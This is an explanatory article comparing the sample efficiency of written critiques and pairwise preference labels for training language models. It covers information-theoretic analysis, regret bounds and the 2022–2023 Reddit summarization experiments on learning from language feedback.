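# Sample efficiency of written critiques compared with pairwise preference labels

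## What critiques and comparison labels are, and how efficiency is counted

Preference learning is the stage of building a language model in which developers adjust the model towards the outputs people want. They mostly rely on comparison labels, also known as pairwise preference labels, for which an annotator reads two outputs to the same prompt and marks the better one. Since 2022, several research groups have argued that a model learns more per annotation from written critiques, in which an annotator describes in free text what is wrong or right with one output. Many researchers call these critiques language feedback. The dispute is about sample efficiency, meaning how much a model improves for a given number of annotations. The answer can depend on whether one counts annotations by item, by minutes of work or by money spent.

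### One summary, annotated three ways

In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022) had a language model summarise Reddit posts. In one post, a woman suspects that her boyfriend visited an ex early in their relationship and lied to her about it. The model summarised this as a single question about whether she should ask her "committed" boyfriend if he lied.

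For a comparison label, an annotator would see that summary beside a second one, such as the woman's own, which mentions that she has already asked him once. The annotator picks one, and the dataset keeps only the pick. A rating is a number or grade for a single output. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues asked annotators to score summaries from 1 to 7 on coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. On this scale, the old-flame summary might earn a high mark for coherence and a low one for coverage.

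The researchers' critique of this summary is six sentences long. They wanted "committed" removed because the post does not stress it. They also wanted the summary to mention that the suspected visit came about four months into the relationship, that the boyfriend had denied it when both were drunk, that he had lied before, and that the woman was unsure about raising the matter again. A language model then read the post, the summary and the critique and wrote a refinement, which is a new version that takes the critique into account. The refinement dropped "committed" and added the timing of the visit, the drunken denial and the earlier lies.

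Critiques vary in size, which matters when counting them. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) told hired annotators to address only the most important shortcoming, as briefly as possible. Those critiques averaged about 20 tokens, the word fragments in which language models process text. The feedback in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) is a borderline case, because annotators highlighted passages they liked or disliked, ticked reasons from a prepared list, and added free text only if they wished. *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a general trade-off in which comparisons are easy to collect but carry little information, while scores and texts about a single output carry more but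 are harder to collect.

### How comparison labels train a model

A comparison label usually reaches the language model by way of a reward model, a second model that learns from human judgements to predict how good an output is. The reward model gives each output y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). Training adjusts the scores so that the preferred outputs come out ahead, on the assumption that

P(annotator prefers A to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)),

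where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of 2 gives about 0.88. Only the difference counts, so adding ten points to both scores leaves the prediction unchanged. A typical pair appears in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey. Two models answer the question of who the South African president is. One replies "Jacob Zuma"; the other names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises the user to check the latest sources. The annotator preferred the second answer, which is more current, longer and more cautious, and the label does not separate these possible reasons.

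One use of a reward model is reinforcement learning, in which the language model writes outputs, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Stiennon and colleagues also subtracted a penalty that grew as the model drifted from its starting point, because a reward model learns from a limited range of outputs and may score unfamiliar ones inaccurately. If training optimizes the scores too strongly, they keep rising while true quality falls, which is called over-optimization. *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, OpenAI's own account of the 2020 study, gives an example. A 28-year-old had asked whether it was too late to take up gymnastics, and the over-optimized summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby".

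In best-of-N sampling, the language model writes N outputs to a prompt, and the system keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. Scheurer and colleagues set N to 64 in their 2023 study. This method leaves the language model unchanged but requires extra computation every time someone uses it. Direct preference optimization uses no separate reward model. It trains the language model directly on the pairs, raising the probability of the preferred output relative to the rejected one.

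### How critiques train a model

Researchers first have to turn a critique into something a model can train on, because the critique contains no score to maximise and no pair to rank.

The most direct way to train on critiques is to fine-tune a model on the refinements, as examples of good output. Scheurer and colleagues call their version Imitation learning from Language Feedback (ILF). A language model reads the prompt, the original output and the critique, then generates several refinements (20 in the 2022 study and 5 in the 2023 study). An automatic check picks the one that best incorporates the critique. In 2022 the team converted the texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and kept the refinement closest to the critique; in 2023 it asked a language model whether each refinement incorporated the feedback. The team calls this selection "best of N" too, although the selecting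 model was not trained on human comparisons of summaries. A model then trains on the prompt and the chosen refinement, and the cycle can repeat with new outputs. Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* that the training example leaves out the critique, so anything in it that the refining model didn't use is lost. Some later methods keep the critique in the model's input during training.

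A refinement can also be paired with the original output for direct preference optimization, with the refinement labelled as preferred and the original as rejected. CH-Wang and colleagues asked a model for a chain of edits, each of which repaired one disliked passage, and made a pair from every two neighbouring versions. No annotator compares the versions in a pair, so the method assumes that each edit is an improvement. CH-Wang and colleagues concede that a half-revised text may be worse than the original if it mixes styles or aims.

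Developers can also use critiques to train the model that judges outputs instead of the one that writes them. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, train a generative reward model, a language model that reads two outputs, writes a critique and gives a verdict. Developers usually reward such a judge when its verdict matches the human label, but with only two possible verdicts it can be right by luck. Wang and colleagues reward it for the similarity between its critique and a human's. Human critiques are difficult to collect in bulk, so the team trains another model to predict this reward for data without critiques. *EnGRICH* (2026), a more recent project of the same kind, uses a training set of 60,000 comparison labels, 12,000 of which have human-derived critiques. Because the critiques supplement the labels in this design, an experiment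 can measure how much they add but not how well they would work in place of labels.

### Four meanings of efficiency

In 2022, Scheurer and colleagues argued that language feedback "conveys more information per human evaluation" than comparisons do. They trained a model on only 100 critiques, and the small number became part of the argument. A later paper, *Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, calls its method, ILF, "user-friendly and sample-efficient" because it needs only a small amount of human-written feedback. But this doesn't show that the method needs fewer critiques than comparison labels. The 2022 phrase also leaves open what to count, which raises at least four questions.

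Taken literally, sample efficiency is how much information each annotation gives about what the annotator wants. A choice between two outputs gives at most one bit, while a six-sentence critique can give much more. Because this measure depends only on the annotations, researchers can study it without training a model.

Improvement per item is how much a model improves for each critique or comparison label used to train it. To measure it, a researcher trains one model on some number of critiques and another on the same number of comparison labels, keeping the starting model and the prompts the same, and asks judges to compare the results. The usual measure is the win rate, the share of cases in which judges prefer one method's output to a stated alternative, with ties counted as half. Forty wins, twenty ties and forty losses make a win rate of 50 percent. The win rate depends heavily on the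 alternative. In 2022 Scheurer and colleagues used summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts, and in 2023 they used considerably better summaries by hired annotators, so the win rates from the two papers are not comparable.

The number of items labeled depends on what counts as an item, because a comparison label requires two outputs and a critique requires one. CH-Wang and colleagues count one training pair from a plain comparison, while their protocol can yield 10.4 on average. These are the comparison itself and one pair for each disliked passage in either response. They warn against simply counting pairs, because different kinds of pairs may not be equally useful for training.

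Improvement per minute accounts for the annotator's time. The annotator has to read the prompt and the output before either task, so the proportion of time that writing adds depends on how long the reading takes. Scheurer and colleagues' annotators needed about three times as long for a critique as for a comparison, whereas CH-Wang and colleagues' full protocol added only 9 percent to the time for a comparison. To yield more improvement per minute, a critique would have to produce more than about three times the improvement of a comparison label in the first case, but only a little over 9 percent more in the second.

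Measuring improvement per unit of money adds wages, recruitment, quality checks and the computing needed to generate refinements. OpenAI paid its contractors by the hour however many summaries they judged, so their wages were proportional to the time they worked, but the other costs need not be. Comparisons at equal budgets are also expensive to run. Because of the cost, OpenAI did not test whether spending the same money on high-quality human-written summaries would have achieved more.

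Which method is more efficient can depend on whether efficiency is measured by items, annotator time, or wages. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 critiques improve a model as much as 2,000 comparison labels do. Critiques are then twice as efficient per item. But if a critique takes three minutes and a label takes one, the critiques take 3,000 minutes and the labels take 2,000, so labels are more efficient per minute. If people who can write good critiques also earn 50% more per hour, the critiques cost 2.25 times as much in wages.

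The result can also depend on the number of annotations. A reward model needs a fair number of labels before its scores are reliable, but once trained, it can score any number of new outputs without further human work, whereas each critique in ILF corrects one output. Critiques might therefore be more efficient at a hundred annotations and less efficient at ten thousand, so a claim about efficiency is incomplete without the number of annotations used.

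### Kinds of evidence

Tayal and colleagues concluded in 2026 that it remains unclear when verbal feedback improves sample efficiency. The available studies differ in which of the four questions they can answer. Theoretical work can bound the information in an annotation, but it cannot establish that any training method uses that information. Experiments with human critiques measure improvement per item on real tasks if they include a comparison-label condition. Without one, they show at most that critiques help. Even with one, the training method often changes along with the annotation. In the 2023 study by Scheurer and colleagues, for example, the critique condition fine-tuned a model, while the comparison-label condition used best-of-64 sampling from a different model, so a gap between the two could come from the annotations or the algorithms.

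Studies that add written reasons to comparison labels avoid part of this difficulty because both arms share the same labels. In other experiments, a strong language model writes the feedback instead of a human. These experiments are cheap to run at scale and easy to control, but they involve no human time or wages to count, and the model's critiques may contain knowledge that an ordinary annotator lacks. Researchers can use measurements of annotation time to convert items to minutes, but only for the task and annotation interface measured.

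The remaining tool is the control, an experimental arm that removes or replaces one ingredient to measure its contribution. For critiques, the important control is refinement without a critique. Scheurer and colleagues included this control by also asking the model to improve its summary with no feedback. Any improvement in that arm comes from the refining model, so only the additional improvement with critiques can be credited to the annotator.

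## How much information a comparison or a critique can carry

A comparison label carries at most one bit, the information needed to settle a question with two equally likely answers. It carries a full bit only if the learner had no idea which output would win and the annotator always picks the better one. When a reward model already gives one output an 88 percent chance of winning, the label carries at most about 0.53 bits, because the learner could usually have guessed it.

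Annotators also disagree. For their 2023 summarization dataset, Scheurer and colleagues had 17 annotators compare summaries of the same 10 Reddit posts, and on average two annotators agreed 70 percent of the time. Suppose that each annotator picks the better summary with probability p, and that errors are independent and equally likely in either direction. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

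p² + (1 − p)² = 0.70,

which gives p ≈ 0.816, or about 82 percent accuracy. The label then carries

1 − H(0.816) ≈ 0.31 bits,

where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the entropy, the uncertainty that remains after seeing the label. The annotators matched the researchers' own choices 81 percent of the time, which fits the estimate if the researchers were nearly always right. It is still a rough figure. Ten posts are few, and annotators probably agree on easy pairs and split on close ones. If 40 percent of the pairs were obvious to everyone and the rest were coin flips, agreement would also be 70 percent, but a label would average 0.4 bits for a learner who knew which pairs were obvious.

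Of the critiques in the same dataset, 77 percent concern coverage, 16 percent accuracy, 5 percent coherence and 2 percent something else. The entropy of these shares is about 1.04 bits, so the category alone can carry slightly more information than a perfect comparison label. Comparing this figure with the 0.31 bits for actual comparison labels would overstate the advantage of critiques, however, because it assumes that annotators never disagree about the category, and Scheurer and colleagues report agreement only for the comparisons. The information also varies widely by category, from 0.38 bits for coverage, the most common complaint, to 4.3 bits for a much rarer one such as coherence.

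The words of a critique could add far more information. If each of its 20 or so tokens were a free choice from a vocabulary of 50,000, the critique would carry more than 300 bits. Real text is much more predictable, and most of the information it does carry has nothing to do with preferences. For example, "It leaves out his lie" and "the lie should be in there" mean the same thing. Information helps only if the learner can connect it to what people want, so a random 20-digit number on the annotation form would carry 66 bits but teach the learner nothing.

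### A measure that counts only useful information

Xu, Nie and colleagues (2026) propose a measure that leaves out the useless bits in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*. In their setting, a learner repeatedly tries an action, such as a solution to a problem, and receives feedback in words. Each action has a reward between 0 and 1 that the learner never sees. The researchers measure the learner's performance by its regret, the total reward it loses by not always choosing the best action.

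A hypothesis, written η, is a text description complete enough to determine how good each action is and what feedback it would receive. For a film recommender, a hypothesis might describe a user's tastes. One hypothesis is true, but the learner does not know which.

A hypothesis verifier is a function ℓ(a, o, η) that returns 0 if feedback o on action a is consistent with hypothesis η, and a penalty of up to 1 otherwise. Xu and colleagues compare it to a software unit test, since passing shows only that nothing has contradicted the hypothesis so far. In their example, a coin lands heads with probability 0, 0.1 or 0.5, and the learner guesses the outcome of a toss. If the learner guesses heads and hears "match", the verifier rules out 0 and leaves the other two. If the learner hears that the guess missed and that the coin seems to favour tails, a good verifier can penalise 0.5, which "miss"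 alone would not justify.

Their results rest on three assumptions. First, the learner can work out from any hypothesis how good each action would be. Second, it has access to a verifier. Third, the feedback is unbiased, meaning that if η is true, no other hypothesis fits the feedback better on average. The third assumption allows random mistakes by the annotator or the verifier, but not systematic ones. The learner does not need to know in advance how annotators turn their wishes into words.

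On this basis Xu and colleagues define the transfer eluder dimension, which extends a measure that Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy introduced in 2013 for learning from rewards. An action a is ε-transfer dependent on earlier actions a₁, …, aₙ if every pair of hypotheses η and η′ that satisfies

Σᵢ ( E[ℓ(aᵢ, O, η)] − ℓᵐⁱⁿ(aᵢ) ) ≤ ε²

also satisfies

|r_η(a) − r_η′(a)| ≤ ε.

The expectation E is over the feedback O that η′ would produce, ℓᵐⁱⁿ is the lowest expected loss that any hypothesis achieves on that feedback, and r_η(a) is the reward of a under η. The first line means that η fits the feedback on the earlier actions almost as well as possible, even though η′ produced it. The second means that the two hypotheses nearly agree about the new action. If some pair meets the first condition and fails the second, the new action is independent of the earlier ones. The dimension, written dim_TE,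 is the length of the longest sequence in which every action is independent of those before it, at some tolerance no smaller than ε. It counts how many times in a row the learner can study all its feedback and still not know how good the next action is. When the dimension is small, each piece of feedback removes much of the learner's uncertainty.

### A problem with five steps

Xu and colleagues illustrate the dimension with a reasoning problem whose hidden solution has L steps, each drawn from a set S of possible steps. The reward is 1 if every step is right and 0 otherwise. With only the reward as feedback, the dimension is O(|S|^L), because a wrong answer rules out only one sequence. If the feedback gives the position of the first wrong step, the dimension falls to O(|S|L), because the learner can work out one step at a time. If the feedback also gives the right step at that position,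 the dimension is O(L). With a full worked solution, it is O(1).

With |S| = 10 and L = 5 there are 100,000 possible solutions, and identifying one takes log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6 bits. If all are equally likely at the start, we can also calculate how many bits the feedback on a first attempt carries on average.

| Feedback on an attempt | Scale of the dimension | Bits from the first attempt |
|---|---|---|
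| Whether all steps are right | 100,000 | 0.0002 |
| Position of the first wrong step | 50 | 0.52 |
| Position and correction of the first wrong step | 5 | 3.7 |
| The full solution | 1 | 16.6 |

The two columns roughly agree. Dividing 16.6 by the bits in each row gives about 92,000, 32, 4.5 and 1, which are close to the dimensions in order of magnitude. A reward of 0 or 1 could carry up to one bit, but the first answer is almost certain to be wrong, so learning that it is wrong gives very little information.

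In the first two rows, the critique is better than the reward because it reports partial progress. This advantage does not depend on language. The position of the first wrong step is a number from 1 to 5, so a scoring rule that awarded a point for each correct step before the first error would carry the same information.

The example omits comparison labels, and its reward row is a poor substitute for them. If an annotator always prefers whichever of two attempts goes further before its first error, the learner can run a knockout contest among the ten options for step one, keeping the rest of the solution fixed. The right option beats every wrong one, so it wins after nine comparisons, however the annotator breaks ties between wrong options. Running one contest for each of the five steps finds the solution in 45 comparisons. Feedback on the position of the first error also needs 45 wrong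 attempts in the worst case, but only about half as many on average, because the learner can stop as soon as a step is right. With a noisy annotator, the learner would have to repeat each comparison several times. Still, the exponential gap in the example is between critiques and an all-or-nothing reward. Compared with reliable comparison labels, locating errors is about twice as efficient, and correcting them is about nine times as efficient.

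### What the dimension guarantees

Xu and colleagues turn the dimension into a guarantee with an algorithm called HELiX. It keeps every hypothesis that fits the feedback about as well as the best one does. If some action is optimal under all the hypotheses that remain, HELiX takes it. Otherwise it follows the hypothesis that promises the highest reward, and so either earns that reward or receives feedback that counts against the hypothesis. After T rounds, the regret is at most of the order

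T^(3/4) · (log N)^(1/4) · √dim_TE,

where N reflects how many meaningfully different hypotheses there are. Algorithms that observe rewards usually achieve √T. The slower rate is the price of assuming almost nothing about the verifier, and Xu and colleagues recover √T when the verifier's penalty is a squared error.

The bound is too loose to predict how many annotations a project needs, so the ranking of the table's rows is more useful than the numbers. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so regret over T rounds can't exceed T, and the bound is informative only when T exceeds the square of the dimension, ignoring constants and logarithms. For the reward row, that means more than ten billion rounds, although a learner could try all 100,000 solutions. For the first-error row, it means more than 2,500 rounds, although 45 wrong attempts are enough.

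A problem can have a large dimension and still be easy to learn. For example, feedback might name the best action but leave the rewards of all the others open. Two hypotheses can then agree with all the feedback and still differ about some other action, and the dimension is infinite. Yet the learner needs only one piece of feedback, and HELiX solves the problem in one step because all its hypotheses agree on what to do. The dimension is therefore part of an upper bound on regret, not a lower one, and Xu and colleagues leave finding a lower bound open. Proving that comparison labels need more annotations than critiques would require a lower bound for the labels, which a large dimension cannot provide.

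Xu and colleagues also prove a general result, Proposition 1, about feedback they call discriminative. Feedback is discriminative if the verifier can tell two hypotheses apart whenever they assign different rewards to the action tried. Formally, the squared difference in reward must be at most a constant C_F times the extra verifier loss of the wrong hypothesis. For such feedback,

dim_TE(H, C_F ℓ, ε) ≤ dim_E(R_H, ε),

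where H is the set of hypotheses, R_H is the set of reward functions they imply, and dim_E is Russo and Van Roy's original dimension for learning from rewards. The proof takes a sequence of actions that are independent in the transfer sense. At each point, two hypotheses fit all the earlier feedback and disagree about the next action. Because the feedback is discriminative, hypotheses that fit it must also nearly agree on the earlier rewards. The sequence is therefore independent in the reward sense too, and cannot be longer than the longest such sequence. Critiques that contain the reward and something more are no harder to learn from than the reward alone.

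Neither pairwise preferences nor written critiques clearly meet the condition. Xu and colleagues classify pairwise preferences as not discriminative, since a preference doesn't show how large either reward is. Many human critiques would also fail. When annotators name only the main shortcoming, as in the 2023 dataset, they might criticize both a good summary and a poor one for omitting the boyfriend's lie.

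### Comparison labels measured against rewards

In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among options and tries to collect as much reward as possible. In the preference-based version, the learner chooses two options each round and finds out only which one the annotator prefers. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes, 2026) studies this version under the Bradley–Terry model, the same assumption that links score differences to choices in reward models.

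Some comparisons carry almost no information. When one option is far better, the annotator picks it nearly every time, and small changes in the gap barely affect the choice. A constant κ measures how severe this effect can be. If rewards range from −5 to 5, κ exceeds 22,000. Several earlier guarantees multiplied the whole regret by κ, which suggested that learning from preferences might be far slower than learning from rewards.

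GINOP, the algorithm of Ben Yahmed and colleagues, chooses the pair with the highest sum of estimated rewards plus a bonus for uncertainty about the difference between the two. The bonus is zero when an option is compared with itself, so the algorithm favours informative comparisons. As learning proceeds, both options in a pair approach the best one and the gap between them closes. Labels are most sensitive to small differences when the gap is near zero. The main term of the regret bound therefore depends on the slope of the σ curve at a gap of zero, which is 1/4, and κ appears only in a second term that does not grow with √T. Ben Yahmed and colleagues conclude from this that preferences are as statistically efficient as direct observations of reward. For rewards that are linear in d features, the main term is of order d√T, which matches a known lower bound.

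The "as efficient" result describes the long run. In the linear case, the second term of the regret bound is of order κd³. With ten features and rewards between −5 and 5, it stays larger than the main term until about a trillion rounds, again ignoring constants and logarithms. It shrinks quickly as the range of rewards narrows. The actual regret may be far below the bound, and in simulations with 30 options and 2,000 rounds, GINOP did better than most existing methods and about as well as the best of them. The learner in these results also chooses its own pairs, while most preference datasets contain pairs sampled in advance, many of which may be lopsided or nearly tied.

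Combining the result that critiques are no worse than rewards with the result that rewards are no worse than preferences does not establish that critiques are at least as good as comparison labels, because Proposition 1 applies only to discriminative critiques and both results compare upper bounds, under different assumptions about noise. Ben Yahmed and colleagues do show that counting bits can be misleading. A numerical reward seems to carry much more information than a choice between two options, yet over many rounds the two support learning at about the same rate, because noise limits how much can be learned from a single number.

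### A prediction and its test

*Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the reasoning-steps example to training. It modifies GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which a model writes several answers to each question and is trained towards those that score above the group's average. In the modified version, Critique-GRPO, the model is also given a critique when all its answers to a question are wrong. It then writes refined answers and is trained on them together with the originals.

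Their Proposition 4.1 gives the worst-case number of attempts needed with each kind of critique. It remains O(|S|^L) with a bare "incorrect", falls to O(|S|L) when the critique locates the first error, and falls to O(L) when the critique corrects that error. For a budget of M attempts that is much larger than |S|L and much smaller than |S|^L, the model should therefore be far more likely to find the solution with informative critiques. In the five-step problem, 1,000 attempts find the solution 1 percent of the time without guidance and every time with the position of each first error.

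Refinement results matched this prediction. Zhang and colleagues took a 7-billion-parameter model that had already been trained with GRPO but still failed all four attempts on 29 percent of its training questions. When GPT-4o, a stronger model, gave it step-by-step critiques, it produced at least one correct refinement for 55 percent of those questions. When it was told only that its answer was incorrect, the figure was 7 percent, and adding the correct final answer did not help. The final answer omits the intermediate steps, so it provides much less than the full solution in the theory.

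In training, average accuracy on eight sets of test questions was 41.2 percent with ordinary GRPO, 44.6 percent with Critique-GRPO and a seven-token "incorrect" critique, and 47.1 percent with step-by-step critiques of about 683 tokens. More than half of the gain came with a critique that gave no information beyond the reward. Some of the gain came from a change to the algorithm. When Zhang and colleagues removed GRPO's penalty for drifting from the starting model, without using any critiques, accuracy rose to 42.7 percent. From that baseline, the bare critique accounts for 2.0 of the 4.4 points gained. In a separate breakdown, adding step-by-step critiques and one random refinement per question raised accuracy by only 0.6 points, while giving more weight to unfamiliar but successful wording raised it by 3.1. Refinement gives the model another try at questions it failed, which may help whatever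 the critique contains. All of these results are compared with training on a reward of 0 or 1, so they do not show how pairwise preference labels would have performed.

Xu and colleagues also tested HELiX with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the games Battleship and Minesweeper, where it earned more reward than ordinary chain-of-thought prompting while using about four times as many tokens. Both methods received the same feedback from the game, so the result is evidence that HELiX's way of exploring helps, but not that critiques are better than other kinds of feedback.

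### Biased, vague and misread critiques

The guarantees weaken when critiques are systematically wrong. If the verifier's average error is as large as Δ, Xu and colleagues find that the regret bound gains a term that grows linearly with the number of rounds, at a rate of order √Δ. With Δ = 0.01, the loss could be around a tenth of the maximum reward in every round, and collecting more critiques of the same kind would not reduce it to zero. Errors in judging actions by a hypothesis, which break the first assumption, have a similar effect.

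Even careful annotators can cause this bias. If the instructions ask for only the most important flaw, critiques will omit the others. Because 77 percent of the critiques were about coverage, a learner that treats unmentioned qualities as acceptable might infer that annotators care little about accuracy, when omissions may simply have been the worst fault of these summaries. The annotators reported that 92 percent of their critiques covered every important shortcoming. If they were right, the problem affected few summaries.

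Outright errors do more damage. When Zhang and colleagues swapped "correct" and "incorrect" in the critiques' verdicts, training became unstable and performance dropped. They took this as evidence that the gains came from valid guidance. Xu and colleagues looked for evidence that the feedback was sound by checking ten games of Battleship by hand. The true hypothesis was among HELiX's candidates at about 96 percent of the steps. But hits and misses in Battleship are unambiguous, whereas a person's taste in summaries can't be checked against a known answer.

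Vague critiques violate no assumption, but they give the learner little to use. The transfer eluder dimension is infinite for random text, and "this could be better" is not much more useful. Sincere critiques also vary in content. The researchers wrote the critiques for their 2022 experiment themselves and often stated what a better summary should include, similar to the third row of the table. The annotators hired in 2023 wrote more varied critiques. The 2022 method, which chose the refinement closest in meaning to the critique, relied on the first kind, and on the 2023 critiques it beat a random choice only 48 percent of the time. Making critiques longer doesn't solve the problem. In the Critique-GRPO experiments, extending them from about 683 to 2,079 tokens lowered average accuracy from 47.1 to 46.0 percent, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of finding the key points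 in a long text.

In practice the verifier is usually the language model itself, so the value of a critique depends on the model that reads it. The same critique can have a small dimension for one model and a large one for another. Scheurer and colleagues found that only the largest models they tried, with 175 billion parameters, followed critiques to a useful degree. Xu and colleagues list this dependence on the model as a limitation of their method, which relies on the model to propose plausible hypotheses and to score actions fairly under each.

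Their theory also concerns a learner that solves one problem with the feedback in its context window, as in the five-step problem, where finding the solution ends the task. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights and has to improve answers to new prompts, so a critique of one Reddit post's summary is useful only if it improves summaries of other posts. Xu and colleagues extend their analysis to a series of changing contexts, but the learner must then have a hypothesis that covers all of them. "Mention that he lied" would have to become a rule like "include the facts that bear on the writer's question", and they assume in their guarantees that the verifier can check such a general rule against a single remark.

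## The summarization experiments with 100 and 5,000 critiques

The claim that models learn more per annotation from critiques goes back to two experiments on summaries of Reddit posts. In 2022, 100 critiques seemed to bring GPT-3 up to the level of the people who had written the posts. In 2023, the same group collected 5,000 critiques and 5,000 comparison labels on the same posts and compared them directly, and the comparison labels gave better results. Both experiments used GPT-3-generation models, which developers have long since replaced, so the win rates matter less today than the experimental design.

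### One hundred critiques in 2022

Scheurer and colleagues took 100 Reddit posts and had InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, summarise each one. Two members of the team wrote critiques of the summaries, and InstructGPT wrote the refinements. OpenAI did not let outside researchers fine-tune InstructGPT, so the team fine-tuned plain GPT-3 on the 100 chosen refinements.

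For the test, a member of the team ranked five summaries of each of 100 new posts: one from each of four systems and one by the Reddit user who wrote the post. The win rates below are against the Reddit user's summary.

| System | Win rate, percent (± standard error) |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on 100 refinements | 51.0 ± 5.0 |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on 100 unrevised summaries | 44.0 ± 5.0 |
| InstructGPT | 35.0 ± 4.8 |
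| GPT-3 | 19.0 ± 3.9 |

The team concluded that 100 critiques had given GPT-3 "roughly human-level summarization ability", but the human summaries in the comparison were casual ones by Reddit users, which were easy to match. When hired annotators summarized such posts for the 2023 study, judges preferred their summaries to the Reddit users' 72 percent of the time.

Most of GPT-3's improvement also happened without any critiques. Fine-tuning on 100 of InstructGPT's unrevised summaries, which required no human annotation, raised the win rate from 19 to 44 percent. Replacing those summaries with refinements added the last 7 points of the 32-point gain. When the judge's rankings of the two fine-tuned models are compared directly, the model trained on refinements won 57 percent of the time, with a standard error of 5 points. That is 1.4 standard errors above an even split, so a result this good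 would be fairly common even if refinements had no real advantage.

The judging is another reason for doubt, because Scheurer and colleagues say that the two people who judged the refinements had not written any critiques but do not say the same of the one person who judged the fine-tuned models. They called the findings initial and planned larger evaluations.

The study had no comparison-label arm. The team collected no comparisons of the summaries and trained no reward model. InstructGPT does not count as such an arm, because it was a general-purpose model that nobody had adapted to these posts. The experiment could show that a model learns something from 100 critiques, but it could not test the paper's argument that a critique conveys more than a comparison does.

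### Five thousand posts annotated three ways

In their 2023 study, Scheurer and colleagues had InstructGPT write three summaries of each of 5,000 training posts. They hired 31 annotators through Surge AI, a data-labelling company. For each post, a single annotator chose the better of the first two summaries, wrote a critique of the third, and then wrote an ideal summary of at most 48 tokens. The study therefore collected equal numbers of comparisons, critiques and ideal summaries, but a critique took about three times as long as a comparison.

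The team fine-tuned GPT-3 separately on the refinements (ILF), on the annotators' ideal summaries and on InstructGPT's unrevised summaries, using 100, 1,000 or 5,000 examples each. Hired judges then ranked summaries of 698 new posts. This time each system had to beat an annotator's ideal summary instead of a Reddit user's. These are the results with 5,000 training examples:

| System | Win rate, percent (± standard error) |
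|---|---|
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on refinements (ILF) | 31.3 ± 1.7 |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on annotators' summaries | 28.9 ± 1.7 |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on unrevised summaries | 27.3 ± 1.7 |
| InstructGPT | 22.5 ± 1.6 |

As in 2022, the refinements beat the unrevised summaries by a modest margin, now 4 points. Between 100 and 5,000 examples, ILF's win rate rose by 11.7 points, while the win rate from fine-tuning on unrevised summaries rose by 7.7. About two thirds of ILF's gain could therefore have come from training on more InstructGPT summaries, regardless of whether anyone had critiqued them.

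The team was surprised that ILF beat fine-tuning on the annotators' own summaries, because judges preferred those summaries to the unrevised ones 83 percent of the time and the refinements to the unrevised ones only 69 percent of the time. One likely reason is that the refinements were closer to GPT-3's own way of writing, which made them easier for it to imitate. The team scored each set of texts by how improbable it was under GPT-3 before any fine-tuning, with lower scores meaning more predictable text. The average was 1.61 for the annotators' summaries, 1.37 for the refinements and 1.19 for the unrevised summaries.

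The advantage over the annotators' summaries was only 2.4 points in this evaluation, though, and 0.6 points when judges ranked the same texts again. A cautious reading is that a critique was about as useful as a written summary and took the annotator slightly less time. The journal version of the work, *Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, accordingly claims greater sample efficiency only over training on demonstrations, which are examples of good output such as these summaries, and not over training on comparison labels.

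### Why 100 critiques no longer helped

With 100 examples, the 2022 result did not hold up. ILF and fine-tuning on unrevised summaries both reached a win rate of 19.6 percent, below InstructGPT's 22.5 percent. That 2.9-point gap is little more than one standard error, so it is safest to say that 100 critiques made no measurable difference.

Scheurer and colleagues list seven differences between the studies that might explain the change, including the reference summaries, the critiques and the rule for selecting refinements.

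The better reference summaries of 2023 explain why every win rate fell, including InstructGPT's, which went from 35.0 to 22.5 percent. But better references should lower all the scores without changing the order of the systems, so they do not explain why ILF fell from first place to below InstructGPT.

The critiques were also more varied than the ones the researchers wrote themselves in 2022, and the researchers think this may be a significant source of the difference. They had also replaced the selection rule, because the old one did not work on the new critiques.

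The refinements were as good as before, which counts against both explanations. Judges preferred the selected refinements to the unrevised summaries 67.0 percent of the time in 2022 and 69.1 percent in 2023, when the evaluation used more posts and independent judges. If crowd-written critiques or the new selection rule had weakened the method, the refinements should have been worse.

The results for unrevised summaries point the same way. In 2022, a model fine-tuned on 100 unrevised summaries beat InstructGPT by 9 points, but in 2023 it trailed by 2.9. That model used no critiques or refinements, so they can't explain the drop. The cause must have affected either the fine-tuning runs in general or the judging.

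The remaining items on the team's list fit this pattern better. In 2022, the team trained GPT-3 on the 100 examples for four passes. In 2023 it used only one, because it had tuned the settings on the annotators' summaries and found that further passes led to overfitting, in which a model memorises its examples instead of learning from them. One pass through 100 examples may have been too little to teach GPT-3 much. The prompts also changed. The 2022 evaluation relied on one team member and 100 posts, and the result of its main comparison could have arisen by chance. The team did not vary these factors one at a time, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

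### Best-of-64 against ILF

To learn from comparison labels, the team trained a reward model and used it for best-of-N sampling, which is simpler than reinforcement learning and was often competitive with it in earlier research. The reward model was OPT-13B, an openly available language model with 13 billion parameters. The team turned each comparison label into two training examples that asked whether a summary was excellent, with "Yes" as the answer for the preferred summary and "No" for the other. This method reached 73.4 percent accuracy, slightly better than the 71.8 percent from the usual method of training on the difference between two scores.

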